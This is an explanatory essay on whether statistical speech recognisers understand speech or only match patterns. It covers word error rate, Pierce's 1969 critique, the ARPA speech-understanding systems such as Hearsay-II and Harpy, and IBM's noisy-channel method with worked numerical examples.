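# Does statistical speech recognition involve understanding, or only pattern matching?

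## What does a speech recogniser do, and what is the dispute about?

A speech recogniser takes recorded or live speech and outputs the words spoken. Engineers call this task automatic speech recognition, or ASR. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines it as mapping a sound wave to the appropriate string of words. People use recognisers to dictate letters, caption videos and talk to digital assistants, and some people who find typing difficult depend on them.

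Machines have responded to speech for about a century. Radio Rex, a toy of the 1920s, was a celluloid dog on a spring. Acoustic energy at around 500 hertz, which is present in the vowel of "Rex", released the spring, so the dog seemed to come when its owner called. Nobody thinks the dog knew its name. Modern recognisers handle vocabularies of 60,000 words or more, and their accuracy makes it harder to dismiss the question of whether a machine that writes down almost every word correctly understands any of them or only matches patterns.

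A speech recogniser's accuracy depends on the speech. Jurafsky and Martin give rough word error rates from about 2023 and 2024: 1.4% for clearly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers, 11% for calls between family members, and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. People seem to speak more slowly and clearly when they read aloud or address a machine than when they talk to each other.

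### Why speech is hard to transcribe

Speech is not divided into separate sounds and words the way print is divided into letters and words. In *Syllable as a Synchronization Mechanism That Makes Human Speech Possible*, Xu (2024) describes how a speaker saying "ma" closes the lips and lowers the soft palate for the consonant and moves the jaw and tongue for the vowel, all within a fifth of a second. Neighbouring sounds alter one another, which phoneticians call coarticulation, so the same consonant leaves different acoustic traces in different words. The linguist Charles Hockett likened speech sounds to raw, coloured Easter eggs crushed into a smear by a wringer. Xu objects that we cannot be so certain the sounds overlap heavily if we do not know where the boundaries between them lie. That objection bears on the theory of speech production, but an engineer still cannot cut a recording into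 letter-sized pieces and read them off.

Word boundaries are also hard to find. Magnuson, You and Hannagan (2024), in *Lexical Feedback in the Time-Invariant String Kernel (TISK) Model*, note that in fluent speech a clear break in the signal is more likely to fall inside a word than between two words. According to *The Edge Factor in Early Word Segmentation*, a study of how infants learn to pick words out of speech, the boundaries in an unfamiliar language are virtually impossible to identify except where a clause or sentence ends, and adults manage in their own language largely because they know how its words usually sound. Early commercial systems avoided the problem by restricting how people spoke. Dragon Dictate, a pioneering dictation product, required speakers to pause between words, as the handbook chapter *Speech Recognition* (2013) recounts. Without such pauses, words turn up inside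 other words. For example, "catalog" contains "cat", "at" and "log", and could pass for "cat a log".

Speakers also leave out many sounds. *Vowel Reduction*, a phonetician's account of casual English, reports that speakers delete or modify as much as 25–30% of the expected sounds, and that commonly neither they nor their listeners notice. "He's" and "he was" can shrink to the same syllable, or to a bare "z". Warner, Brenner and colleagues (2022), in *Native Listeners' Use of Information in Parsing Ambiguous Casual Speech*, cite an experiment on the common Dutch word *mogelijk* ("possibly"), which speakers in conversation may reduce to something like "mok". Listeners identified the word only about half the time when they heard the reduced form by itself, but had little trouble when they heard it in its original context.

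Different strings of words can sound nearly alike. Someone who says "recognize speech" quickly will drop the "g", and the result is very close to "wreck a nice beach". Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Wrecking a nice beach*, credits the example to Manfred Schroeder, an acoustician at Bell Labs whose speech-coding machine often turned one phrase into the other. The earliest printed use that Liberman's readers found is in a 1973 paper by N. Rex Dixon, who paired it with "relationship" and "real Asian ship". Dixon worried that nearby context often fails to show which phrase was said, since either fits "It became apparent that the … was not very good". Some words, such as "scent" and "cent", sound identical, and a transcriber has to pick a spelling.

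Warner and colleagues studied how listeners tell "he's" from "he was" in phrases taken from real telephone conversations. They gave people different parts of the evidence, sometimes the written sentence with a blank in it and sometimes the recorded sound. Meaning and grammar helped in some conditions, but listeners relied mainly on the sound in and near the ambiguous words, which was strong enough to overturn the reading that everything else favoured. This suggests that, at least for these words, accurate transcription doesn't always require following the conversation. Phrases like "wreck a nice beach" are a real problem, but not a typical one.

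### The levels at which a listener can grasp an utterance

Suppose someone on a hospital ward says, "Do not give the patient the red pills." A listener can take this in at several levels. A person with no English may catch the sounds well enough to repeat them, and a person with some English picks out the words. The next level is the structure of the sentence, in which "not" goes with "give", the patient is the recipient and the pills are the thing to withhold. After that is the literal meaning, an instruction not to give certain pills to a certain person. The last level is what the speaker intends, which could be a warning about an allergy or, if the speaker is an actor rehearsing a scene, no instruction at all.

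Researchers who study conversation divide the process a little differently, because they are interested in what two people must achieve together. Clark (2012), in *Grounding*, gives an example in which Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. Nina, unsure that she has heard the last phrase, says "Have a car?", and answers "No" only when Roger confirms it. She had to be sure of the words before she could deal with the question. Clark and Krych (2004) arrange four such levels from bottom to top, beginning with getting the other person's attention. Fernández (2016), in course slides on dialogue, names them contact, perception, understanding and uptake, and describes how each can fail. We may not realise that someone is addressing us, not hear properly, not know a word, or not see the relevance of what the speaker said.

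Transcription means writing down the words that were said, whatever they mean. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished reporting someone's words from reporting their meaning. According to the study notes *Austin How to Do Things with Words 1955* (2011), "He said 'The cat is on the mat'" reports the words, whereas "He said that the cat is on the mat" reports the meaning. A transcript is a report of the first kind, and a typist can produce a good one from a lecture they don't understand.

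A transcript belongs to the level of words, but making one may require evidence from higher levels. Nina had to hear Roger before she could understand him, so success at the higher levels depends on success at the lower ones. Evidence can also pass downward. A listener who knows that the talk is about computers has a reason to write "speech" rather than "beach", and that reason comes from well above the level of words. Much of the dispute is about whether a machine can transcribe well without using any evidence from those higher levels.

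### What word error rate measures

Researchers grade recognisers by word error rate. They compare the output with a human transcript, called the reference, and find the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns the reference into the output.

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words in the reference

The number of insertions has no limit, so the error rate can exceed 100%. The eight-word sentence from the hospital ward can serve as the reference.

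| Output | Edits | Word error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do give the patient the red pills | 1 deletion ("not") | 1/8 = 12.5% | reversed |
| Don't give patient red pills | 1 substitution ("don't" for "do"), 3 deletions ("not", "the", "the") | 4/8 = 50% | kept |

The output that could harm the patient has a quarter of the error rate of the harmless one. Scoring tools commonly expand contractions before counting errors, so "don't" becomes "do not" and the harmless output's rate falls to 25%, still twice that of the dangerous output. A nurse who understood the order perfectly and wrote "Keep the red pills away from this patient" would have an error rate of 100%.

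The pills example is invented, but recognisers do make this kind of error. In *SMART*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial recognisers on a sentence from a TED talk, "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story." One dropped the "not" and had a word error rate of 8.33%. The other kept it but inserted "Uh, well" at the start, and had a rate of 16.67%. If the scorer stripped out "uh" first, the two would tie. Gu and colleagues also used a language model to judge, error by error, whether the meaning had suffered. Over the whole test set, the recogniser with the lower overall error rate (9.64% against 11.13%) had slightly more errors in passages whose meaning had changed (3.60% against 3.42%). The gap is small, and it depends on an automatic judge that agreed well but not perfectly with human annotators. Still, it shows that counting errors and weighing them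 by their effect on meaning can rank two systems differently.

Some recent studies measure changes in meaning directly. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of software that drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients, separately counts the dialogues in which a transcript turns "no fever" into "fever" or the reverse. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) replaces the count of edits with a measure of similarity in meaning, which raises the error in one negation example from 0.33 to 0.67. Recognisers also get names wrong. In 2019 Liberman, in Language Log's *Canoe schemata nama gary anaconda*, found two wrong words in a 41-word passage of an automatic lecture transcript, a rate of 4.9%, which he called excellent. One of the two errors turned the name of the speaker's thesis adviser, Nat Durlach, into "NAT direct".

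Jurafsky and Martin report general agreement that a measure that gave more weight to important words would be better, but no agreement on one that suits every application. Word error rate therefore remains the standard. A low rate is good evidence that a recogniser gets words right, but it is not direct evidence about whether the recogniser uses meaning. Finding that out requires looking at which errors it makes as well as how many.

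### Two claims, not one

People who say that recognisers work "without understanding a word" often mean two different things. The first, the claim of no understanding, is that a speech recogniser does not understand what it transcribes. The second, the claim of avoidance, is that engineers achieved good transcription by avoiding the hard part of language, its grammar and meaning, and never solved it.

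Whether engineers avoided the problem of meaning and whether the machine understands anything are separate questions. Engineers might have ignored every theory of meaning and still have built a system whose statistics amount to some grasp of it. Or transcription might never have required meaning, in which case the machine understands nothing, but it is odd to say that its makers avoided a problem they did not face.

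Linguists such as Geoffrey Pullum are drawn to the claim that speech recognisers understand nothing, because the systems they describe need only tell one noise from another and make no use of what a phrase means. People who judge understanding by performance tend to resist this claim, since picking the sensible string out of several that sound alike is part of what we ordinarily mean by understanding. The claim that the field avoided the problem of understanding appeals to people who look at its history, including many of its engineers, because accuracy rose while designers left out grammar and meaning. Neatorama's *Rest in Peas* (2010), a digest of an essay by Robert Fortner, attributes much of the progress to a "conscious rejection of the deeper dimensions of language". People who study the remaining errors are more doubtful. Liberman, for example, attributed many of them to a lack of common-sense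 reasoning, which suggests that the field only postponed the hard part.

The phrase "only acoustic features" needs care, because critics sometimes apply it to recognisers as if it were a plain description from which a lack of understanding followed. Pullum, in an essay excerpted in Durusau's *Speech Recognition vs. Language Processing* (2013), calls speech recognition "noise-burst classification". His example is a bank's telephone line that asks callers whether they want to pay a bill or transfer funds. That system only has to distinguish two expected phrases that sound quite different, so the description is fair for that job.

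Transcribing whatever anyone might say is a different task. The course notes *Sound and Human Speech* state that neither syntax nor semantics plays a major role in speech recognition, which seems to support Pullum, but they also describe the usual statistical recogniser as combining two scores. One measures how well the sound fits a proposed string of words, and the other, learned from text, measures how probable that string is. The second score will probably be high for "I like turtles" and low for "Turtles sing table", whatever the sound. A recogniser of this design therefore does not use "only acoustic features". Experiments are needed to determine whether the statistics of word strings carry anything that deserves to be called meaning.

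## Why was accurate transcription once thought to need a mind?

The best-known statement of the view that a machine must understand speech to transcribe it is "Whither Speech Recognition?", a three-page letter published in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in 1969. John R. Pierce, who wrote it, was a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system. In the abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces in a set of slides, Pierce wrote that the field had glamour and money, but that its results "have been less glamorous" and general-purpose recognition "seems far away". He added a remark by the psychologist William James that much of what we think we hear when someone speaks comes from our own memory.

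Pierce held that people recognise ordinary speech by using their general sense of what a conversation is about to guess what the speaker must have said, rather than by identifying each sound or word. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a retrospective that takes Pierce's title, summarises his main example. On a noisy train, native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. The same sound reaches both, so the native speakers must be using something besides the sound. From this Pierce concluded that a "general phonetic typewriter", a machine that types whatever anyone says to it, is "simply impossible" unless it has intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's.

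Pierce's claim is conditional and concerns a general machine. He accepted that a device could tell a few words apart, and put the accuracy of existing systems at about 95% for small vocabularies and few speakers, though he saw no economically sound use for them. He did not say that no machine could ever have the intelligence required.

His argument has a gap, because the human way of recognising speech need not be the only one. It also moves quickly from memory to intelligence. *Pierce's harsh criticism*, a reader's notes on the letter, quotes more of the passage from James, who explains that we hear foreign actors badly, and actors at home well on equally slight evidence, because our minds are fuller of English "verbal associations". An association between words is much simpler than a sense of what a conversation is about, and a machine might have the first without the second.

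Pierce also compared people in the field to "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers". According to Furui, he complained that they accumulated experience but did no real experiments. Because of the letter, Bell Laboratories stopped its work on speech recognition for several years, until Itakura, a researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, came and restarted it. In his 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher Frederick Jelinek, Liberman writes that two interventions by Pierce, one against machine translation and one against speech recognition, halted most American research in both fields. Pierce argued that engineering done ahead of the basic science wasted time and money.

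### The reply in John McCarthy's files

An unfinished draft reply to Pierce, dated 29 November 1969, survives among the computer files of John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name. Presumably he wrote it, although it uses "we" throughout. McCarthy explains that he is replying more out of respect for Pierce's influence over research funding than for his arguments, and he accuses Pierce of having done a "hatchet job" on machine translation.

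McCarthy, however, concedes much of the central point. He agrees that speakers often leave out phonetic information that is nominally part of their words, and that typing their speech in standard English often requires understanding. He then lists four mitigating circumstances.

McCarthy first points out that nobody yet knew how much spoken English a machine could transcribe from phonetic and grammatical clues alone. This point matters most for the later history because it turns Pierce's "impossible" into a question of degree that experiments could answer. McCarthy next suggests that a machine might write down the sounds a speaker actually made and leave a human reader or another program to make sense of them. That would be useful, but it changes the task, since the reader or second program would still have to choose between "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach". He also observes that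 when a person talks directly to a computer, the program may be able to use the same limits on which messages make sense that a human listener uses. A flight-booking program, for instance, can be designed to expect cities and dates. Finally, he notes that research on the meaning of English was under way, "albeit even more slowly" than research on speech, and that engineers could connect the two when the work on meaning was ready.

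McCarthy reported that a PDP-10, a large computer of the period, could recognise 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy, which he said was not good enough. With machines ten times faster, and some way to show speakers which words the computer had recognised, he expected useful results in limited jobs such as controlling a shared computer by voice. People talk four to ten times as fast as they type, so he saw a large potential gain from speech input. Pierce had dismissed this gain, comparing speaking to a computer with steering a car by reins and shouts.

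### How much listeners guess

Pierce supported his account of human listening with James and with anecdotes, but psychologists had already done relevant experiments. In 1951 George Miller, George Heise and William Lichten compared how well people recognise words through noise with and without a sentence around them. At some levels of noise, the sentence raised the share of words that listeners got right by as much as 30 percentage points. This supports Pierce, but later researchers found that they could control the benefit by changing how many words would plausibly fit the sentence, and they built a clinical hearing test on that principle. So context helps listeners at least partly by shortening the list of candidate words, and understanding may not be the only way to shorten it.

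Listeners can even hear sounds that are absent. For a 1970 paper, Richard Warren recorded the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city." He replaced 120 milliseconds of the recording with a cough of the same length, removing the first "s" of "legislatures" and the edges of the neighbouring sounds, which might have revealed the missing sound. He told listeners to expect a cough, then asked them to circle its exact position on a typed copy of the sentence and say whether it had completely replaced the circled sounds. According to A Medley of Potpourri's *Phonemic Restoration Effect* (2020), an encyclopedia-style account, 19 of the 20 listeners did not notice that anything was missing.

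In a follow-up, *Speech perception and phonemic restorations*, Warren and Obusek report that the restored sound seemed as real as the sounds that were present, and the cough seemed to occur alongside them. Listeners use what comes both before and after the gap. When the gap is silent instead of filled by a cough, they locate the interruption more accurately and restore the sound less often. The mind seems to fill a gap more readily when something could have masked the missing sound.

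These results confirm James's remark about memory but give less support to Pierce's stronger claim. A listener can restore the "s" without knowing anything about state government. Only one common English word fits "legi-latures", so a pronouncing dictionary would be enough. Other evidence is mixed. Listeners needed context to recognise the reduced Dutch *mogelijk*, but relied mainly on sound to tell "he's" from "he was".

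Psychologists also disagree about whether a listener's knowledge changes hearing itself or only the decision about what was said. The standard example is the Ganong effect. Experimenters make a series of sounds that shade gradually from "s" to "sh" and ask listeners which they hear. As Magnuson and colleagues explain, people choose "s" more often when the series runs from "kiss" to "kish" than when it runs from "iss" to "ish", because "kiss" is a word and the others are not.

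In TRACE, a computer model by James McClelland and Jeffrey Elman, this happens because knowledge of words changes what is heard. *Phonetic categorization in phonological lexical neighborhoods* (2024) describes the model's three layers of units, for acoustic features, phonemes (speech sounds) and words. Sound excites feature units, which excite phoneme units, which excite word units. Units in the same layer inhibit one another, so rival words compete. Each word unit also sends excitation back down to its own phonemes. An ambiguous sound after "ki" partly excites "kiss", which strengthens "s" and shifts perception of the sound itself towards "s".

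Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2018), in *Commentary on “Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models”*, defend the other position. They and their collaborators built a family of models, including Merge and Shortlist B, in which information travels only upward, from sounds to words. A later step combines evidence from the sound with knowledge of the words to produce the listener's answer. *Spoken word recognition without a TRACE* (2013) describes Shortlist B as having a realistic vocabulary of 20,000 words. The model is Bayesian, so it weighs evidence from the sound together with how probable each word was beforehand.

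Norris and his collaborators had long argued that feedback makes a model prone to hallucination. If someone says "phomeme" by mistake, the word "phoneme" will strengthen the missing "n", and the model will fail to detect the error. In *Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models* (2018), Magnuson and others answer that TRACE, a model with feedback, gives priority to the sound. "Phomeme" would activate "phoneme", but less than the correct pronunciation would, and the model would keep the evidence for the "m". In their simulations with noisy input, feedback improved recognition of most words, but not all. Norris and colleagues reply that this result belongs to one class of model and has no bearing on the larger theoretical question. That seems logically right, since feedback could help TRACE without existing in people.

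Pierce's argument doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right, because both accept that listeners combine what they hear with what they know. But the knowledge in these models is a vocabulary, and none of them represents what a conversation is about. If Norris and his collaborators are right, a system can also keep the two kinds of evidence separate until the end, which would make an engineer's job easier.

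### The ARPA project and its test of understanding

Most early builders of speech recognisers concentrated on sound. *Machine recognition of human language*, a 1960s survey, distinguishes acoustic, linguistic and semantic levels of recognition, and reports that serious research on the linguistic level had only recently begun. In 1971, two years after Pierce's letter, the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) began a five-year programme in what it called speech understanding, which gave serious attention to the linguistic and semantic levels. Its planners accepted Pierce's premise that sound was not enough, but avoided his conclusion by requiring the machine to know about only a very small world, much as McCarthy had suggested.

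*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) lists the programme's goals. A system should accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room with a good microphone. It should handle 1,000 words, with "a highly artificial syntax and highly constrained task". It should make less than 10% semantic error, run at a few times real time on a computer that executed 100 million instructions a second, and be ready for demonstration in 1976 "with a moderate chance of success". Steve Crocker, who ran the programme in its first years, remembered even narrower terms. Gilmore's *Historical Tracing from Concept to Reality over 5 decades?* (2020) quotes him describing male American broadcast speech in a clean environment, with no requirement to work in real time.

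In its document-retrieval task, Hearsay-II turned each spoken request into a database query. Erman and colleagues counted a sentence as understood, with no "semantic error", if the query was identical to the one a perfect transcript would have produced. So if the system heard "List these articles" when the speaker had said "List those articles", the query would probably still be correct. Hearsay-II got at least one word wrong in 19% of its test sentences but produced the wrong query in only 9%, so about half of its faulty transcripts still led to the right query.

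This is a better test of usefulness than word error rate, but a weak test of understanding in any richer sense. It requires the right response within a task the designers had fully mapped out, and leaves open whether a program that finds articles by Feigenbaum understands what an article is.

Arthur Samuel thought the ARPA programme had its priorities backwards. In *The Case for the Voice Typewriter*, Samuel (1973) argued that understanding speech was "a very much harder task" than transcribing it. Pierce had said that a machine could not type without understanding. Samuel replied, in effect, that a machine could make limited use of meaning while typing and never have to understand. His proposed system would use meaning, along with grammar and pronunciation rules, to help resolve ambiguous sounds, but would not try to establish the meaning of the whole. He complained that the ARPA groups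 looked for the meaning without seriously trying to find out which words the speaker had used. He had "little doubt" that someone would build a voice typewriter.

### Hearsay-II

Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes Hearsay-I, the first of several systems built by the group at Carnegie Mellon University. The group demonstrated it in June 1972. One of its tasks was to recognise spoken chess moves, and a semantic module rejected partial interpretations that were meaningless given the position on the board. This is about as close as any of these systems came to Pierce's listener, who knows what the conversation is about. Hearsay-I got 7% of words wrong on chess, against 45% over a wide range of tasks. Reddy attributes the better result to careful training for the task, so it's unclear how much the board contributed.

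Its successor, Hearsay-II, answered questions about a collection of abstracts on artificial intelligence, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Its grammar had "topic", "author", "year" and "publisher" where an ordinary grammar has a category such as "noun". A request for papers by an author could therefore contain a surname in the right place but not a date. The designers had thus written a good deal of meaning into the rules about which words could follow which.

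The system consisted of thirteen independent programs, which the designers called knowledge sources. Each did one job, such as finding syllables, checking grammar or rating how well a word matched the sound. They communicated only through a shared database, the blackboard, which had separate levels for segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Any program could write a hypothesis on the blackboard, with its position in the recording and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. A new hypothesis could trigger other programs, and a scheduler selected the most promising of the waiting actions.

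Erman and colleagues follow one spoken question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", through the whole process. The recording lasts 2.25 seconds. One program divides it into segments and compares each with templates for 98 speech-like sounds. Another proposes likely types of syllable, usually three to eight candidates for each position. A third looks up the words that contain those syllables. It proposes 90 words, of which four are correct ("are", "by", "and" and "Feldman"). The system has not yet proposed "any" or "Feigenbaum".

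The next program looked for words that could be neighbours, both in the recording and in the grammar, which allowed only 1.7% of all possible pairs. It produced four fragments to build on. "Are" at the beginning and "and Feldman" at the end were right, while "eight" and "Shaw and Marvin" were wrong. The system then worked outward from the more promising fragments. After "are", the grammar permitted 292 words. The system compared them with the sound and eliminated 277. "Reddy", the name of one of the system's designers, was rated highest, at 85, while the correct word, "any", was rated 65.

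Meanwhile the system worked backward from "and Feldman". The grammar permitted 100 words there, and 24 of them matched the sound well enough to keep. "Feigenbaum" scored highest at 80, followed by "Weizenbaum" at 70. Before "Feigenbaum" the best candidate was "by", and before "by" the system found "any" again. Because "any" was also the last word of "are any", the program that joined phrases merged the two pieces into a complete sentence. The system considered alternatives, including one that began "Are Reddy cited by", but none beat the sentence it had. A final program turned the sentence into a database query that narrowed the current list of citations to those by the two authors.

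Here the machine did something like what Pierce said people do. "Reddy" matched the sound better than "any", but it lost because it did not lead to a useful continuation. The "general sense" that guided the machine, however, was a set of permitted word orders for one small task. That was enough to make up for its poor recognition of words from sound. From sound alone, the system produced a list of candidate words that included only about 75% of the words people had actually said, and a correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth among the twenty or so competing for the same stretch of speech.

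Errors increased when the designers loosened the restrictions on vocabulary and grammar. In an experiment with 34 sentences, semantic error ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% depending on those restrictions. The order of processing also affected accuracy. The error rate was 33% when processing started from the most reliable fragments, wherever they fell in the sentence, and 53% when it went from left to right. Hearsay-II's builders took such results as evidence for a flexible system that selects where to look next as it works.

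### Harpy

Bruce Lowerre, a graduate student in the same group, took a different approach. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), grew out of a comparison between Hearsay-I and Dragon, which another student, James Baker, had demonstrated in 1974. Baker had put the pronunciation, grammar and meaning of the task into a single network, and Dragon searched every path through it. Reddy reports that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times more slowly. Lowerre kept the single network, dropped the probabilities that Baker had attached to its connections, and searched only the most promising paths.

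Harpy did its preparation before anyone spoke. Erman and colleagues illustrate this with a toy language of six sentences. A user may say "please help" followed by "me" or "us", or "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". A program called a compiler first turns the grammar into a network of words, in which each permitted sentence is a path from start to finish. It then replaces each word with a small graph of the ways people pronounce it, and applies rules for how neighbouring words change each other's sounds. The result is one network of speech sounds. For the task with the 1,011-word vocabulary, the network had 15,000 nodes and took the computer 13 hours to build.

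To recognise a sentence, Harpy looked for the path that best matched the recording. It used a method called beam search, which deals with the segments of sound one at a time from left to right:

1. Extend every surviving path to the nodes that can come next.
2. Score how well each new node matches the current segment, and add this to the path's total.
3. If several paths have reached the same node, keep the best.
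4. Drop any path whose total has fallen too far behind the leader's.

Harpy kept many paths when the evidence was unclear, which slowed the search, and dropped most of them when one was well ahead. It typically had to match only about 3% of the network. The search did not apply grammar rules or check whether a sentence made sense, because the compiler had already built both constraints into the network. Paths that made no sense for the task were mostly absent. For the same reason, Harpy could not have transcribed a sentence that its designers had left out, however clearly someone said it.

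### The results of 1976

When the programme ended in September 1976, four systems had official results. Computation is measured in millions of instructions per second of speech, and the target was about 300. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows to come next, so a higher figure means a harder task.

| System | Task | Branching factor | Test | Semantic error | Computing cost |
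|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | finding documents | 33 | 184 sentences, 5 speakers | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | finding documents | 33 | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 9% | 85 |
| Hearsay-II | finding documents | 46 | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | planning travel | 196 | 124 sentences, 3 speakers | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | retrieving data | 105 | 54 sentences, 1 speaker | 76% | 92 |

Bolt Beranek and Newman built HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean". At first, people did the work of the parts of the system that its designers had not yet worked out, and programs gradually replaced them. SDC stands for the System Development Corporation. Another system, from the Stanford Research Institute, never became fully operational on a large vocabulary.

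Harpy was the only system that clearly met the goals, and it did so at about a tenth of the permitted cost. Reddy called the project one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. The table is not a reliable ranking of all the designs, however. HWIM's users could say far more at each point than Harpy's, and Hearsay-II's error nearly tripled when its branching factor rose from 33 to 46. Hearsay-II was also tested on only 22 sentences, so its 9% error amounts to two sentences. Reddy gives a 16% error for Hearsay-II on the grammar it shared with Harpy, measured on about 100 recordings from its training data, which should have made the test easier.

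Harpy's lead over Hearsay-II is more informative, because the two systems had the same vocabulary and grammar. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, suggest three causes, of which only the first concerns how a machine should use its knowledge. Harpy needed little computation, so it could keep a path that looked weak until later evidence supported it, whereas Hearsay-II had to decide early and sometimes discarded the right answer. Harpy also had better rules for how words affect each other's sounds at their boundaries, which Erman and colleagues regard as an accident of the two projects' histories. And Harpy's builders had tested and adjusted it much more, partly because each test took so little computation.

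The comparison is therefore some evidence that a recogniser doesn't need to reason about a sentence while listening to it. In a closed task, its builders can work out beforehand what people might sensibly say, and a simple search can choose among those sentences. Harpy didn't need to understand the task itself, but it still relied on knowledge of meaning, because people who understood the task had written its grammar and specified where authors and topics could appear. Its success also doesn't show that statistics beat rules, since its grammar consisted of hand-written rules with no probabilities.

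Harpy also leaves Pierce's claim about a general typewriter untouched, because it was a limited device, and Pierce had said such devices were possible, though he doubted their value. Erman and colleagues expected Harpy to be hard to extend to tasks that needed more complex kinds of knowledge, because everything had to fit into one uniform network, which grew very large as the language became more complex. Reddy saw the same difficulty with vocabularies above 10,000 words, though he did not think it insurmountable. Hearsay-II's designers had wanted a system that could respond sensibly to sentences outside any fixed list, which Harpy was not designed to do.

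Participants later remembered the project differently. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) says that its task was questions about warships, from a grammar called Resource Management, and that Dragon was clearly the best recogniser. Hearsay-II's builders, in a more detailed 1980 account written closer to the events, describe the task for both Carnegie Mellon systems as finding documents and name Harpy as the winner. Jelinek's preference for Dragon is understandable, since Baker's network of probabilities resembled the methods that Jelinek's group at IBM was developing.

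IBM's group attended the ARPA meetings but did not compete. Erman and colleagues note that IBM's stated goals included relying little on the strong restrictions of grammar and task that the ARPA systems exploited, and that people usually called IBM's work speech recognition to distinguish it from speech understanding. Without those restrictions, a designer can't list everything a speaker might say, so IBM's researchers decided to estimate how likely a sentence was by counting words in large amounts of text.

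## How does a statistical recogniser choose its words?

IBM set up a speech recognition group in early 1972. According to Jelinek, the company feared that computers would soon be fast enough for every existing use, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would need a great deal of computing. Jelinek took over the group late that summer. He had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through unreliable channels, and the group's method came from that field. Jelinek, Bahl and Mercer (1975) contrasted it with most other work on speech recognition, which they placed "in an artificial intelligence framework".

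### The noisy-channel rule

Jelinek's group treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. A speaker starts with a string of words, W. The speaker's voice, the room, the microphone and the first stage of processing turn W into a sound signal, A. The recogniser has only A, and looks for the W with the highest P(W|A), the probability of the words given the sound.

This probability is hard to estimate directly, because hardly any recording of a sentence ever occurs twice. But there are two ways to write the probability that a speaker says W and that the signal A results:

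P(W and A) = P(W|A) × P(A)

P(W and A) = P(A|W) × P(W)

The two right-hand sides must be equal, and dividing both by P(A) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) ÷ P(A)

P(A) is the probability of the signal itself. The recogniser has only one recording to work from, so P(A) is the same for every candidate string and cannot affect which one scores highest. The recogniser therefore follows the noisy-channel rule and chooses the W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W).

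The acoustic model estimates P(A|W), the probability that these words would produce this sound. The language model estimates P(W), the probability that someone would say these words at all. Jelinek says that his group at IBM invented both terms. Splitting the system this way lets engineers train the two models on different material. The acoustic model needs recordings with transcripts, which are expensive, but the language model needs only text.

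An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts interact. Multiplying many small probabilities gives numbers too tiny to handle, so programs add their logarithms instead. These logarithms are negative, and the recogniser chooses the candidate whose total is closest to zero. Suppose it compares two candidates for the same recording, first with a language model trained on general text and then with one trained on writing about the coast.

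| Words | Sound | Language (general) | Total (general) | Language (coastal) | Total (coastal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognize speech | −100 | −12 | **−112** | −19 | −119 |
| wreck a nice beach | −99 | −20 | −119 | −15 | **−114** |

The sound slightly favours "wreck a nice beach". If the scores are natural logarithms, its one-point lead means it fits the sound about 2.7 times as well. But the general language model makes "recognize speech" about 3,000 times as probable, which outweighs the sound. With the coastal model, "wreck a nice beach" wins, although the recording and its sound scores are the same. This would happen even if the speaker had said "recognize speech", so a language model trained on the wrong kind of text can introduce an error.

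### Scoring the sound

A recogniser first turns the recording into numbers. Rabiner and Juang (2004) describe the standard method in *Statistical Methods for the Recognition and Understanding of Speech*. Every 10 milliseconds, a program computes about 13 numbers that summarise how the sound's energy is spread over high and low frequencies. It then adds how fast each number is changing and how fast that rate is changing, which makes 39 numbers for each slice of sound, or frame.

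Engineers model about 50 phones (speech sounds) and use a pronouncing dictionary to string them into words, because modelling every English word separately would take far too many recordings. Each phone gets a hidden Markov model, a chain of states through which the speaker passes while making the sound. The states are hidden because the recording does not show when the speaker moves from one to the next. The model includes the probability that a given state would produce a given frame, and the probability of staying in a state or moving on. The option of staying allows for slow speakers, since a drawn-out "s" spends more frames in the same state.

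In a very small example, again with invented numbers, three frames contain the "s" and "p" at the start of "speech", and each phone has a single state. The probability of staying in a state is 0.6, and the probability of moving on is 0.4.

| Frame | Probability if the speaker is making "s" | Probability if the speaker is making "p" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

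The speaker must start with "s" and end with "p", so the only open question is which phone the middle frame belongs to:

- s, s, p: 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.5) × (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.0672
- s, p, p: 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.25) × (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.0336

Adding the two gives 0.1008 as the probability of this sound given "sp". The slides of IntroHLT's *Neural Methods in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), a university lecture, give the same general formula, which multiplies the two kinds of probability along each path and then sums over all the paths. Nobody has to mark where one sound stops and the next begins, which avoids the problem that speech has no clear boundaries.

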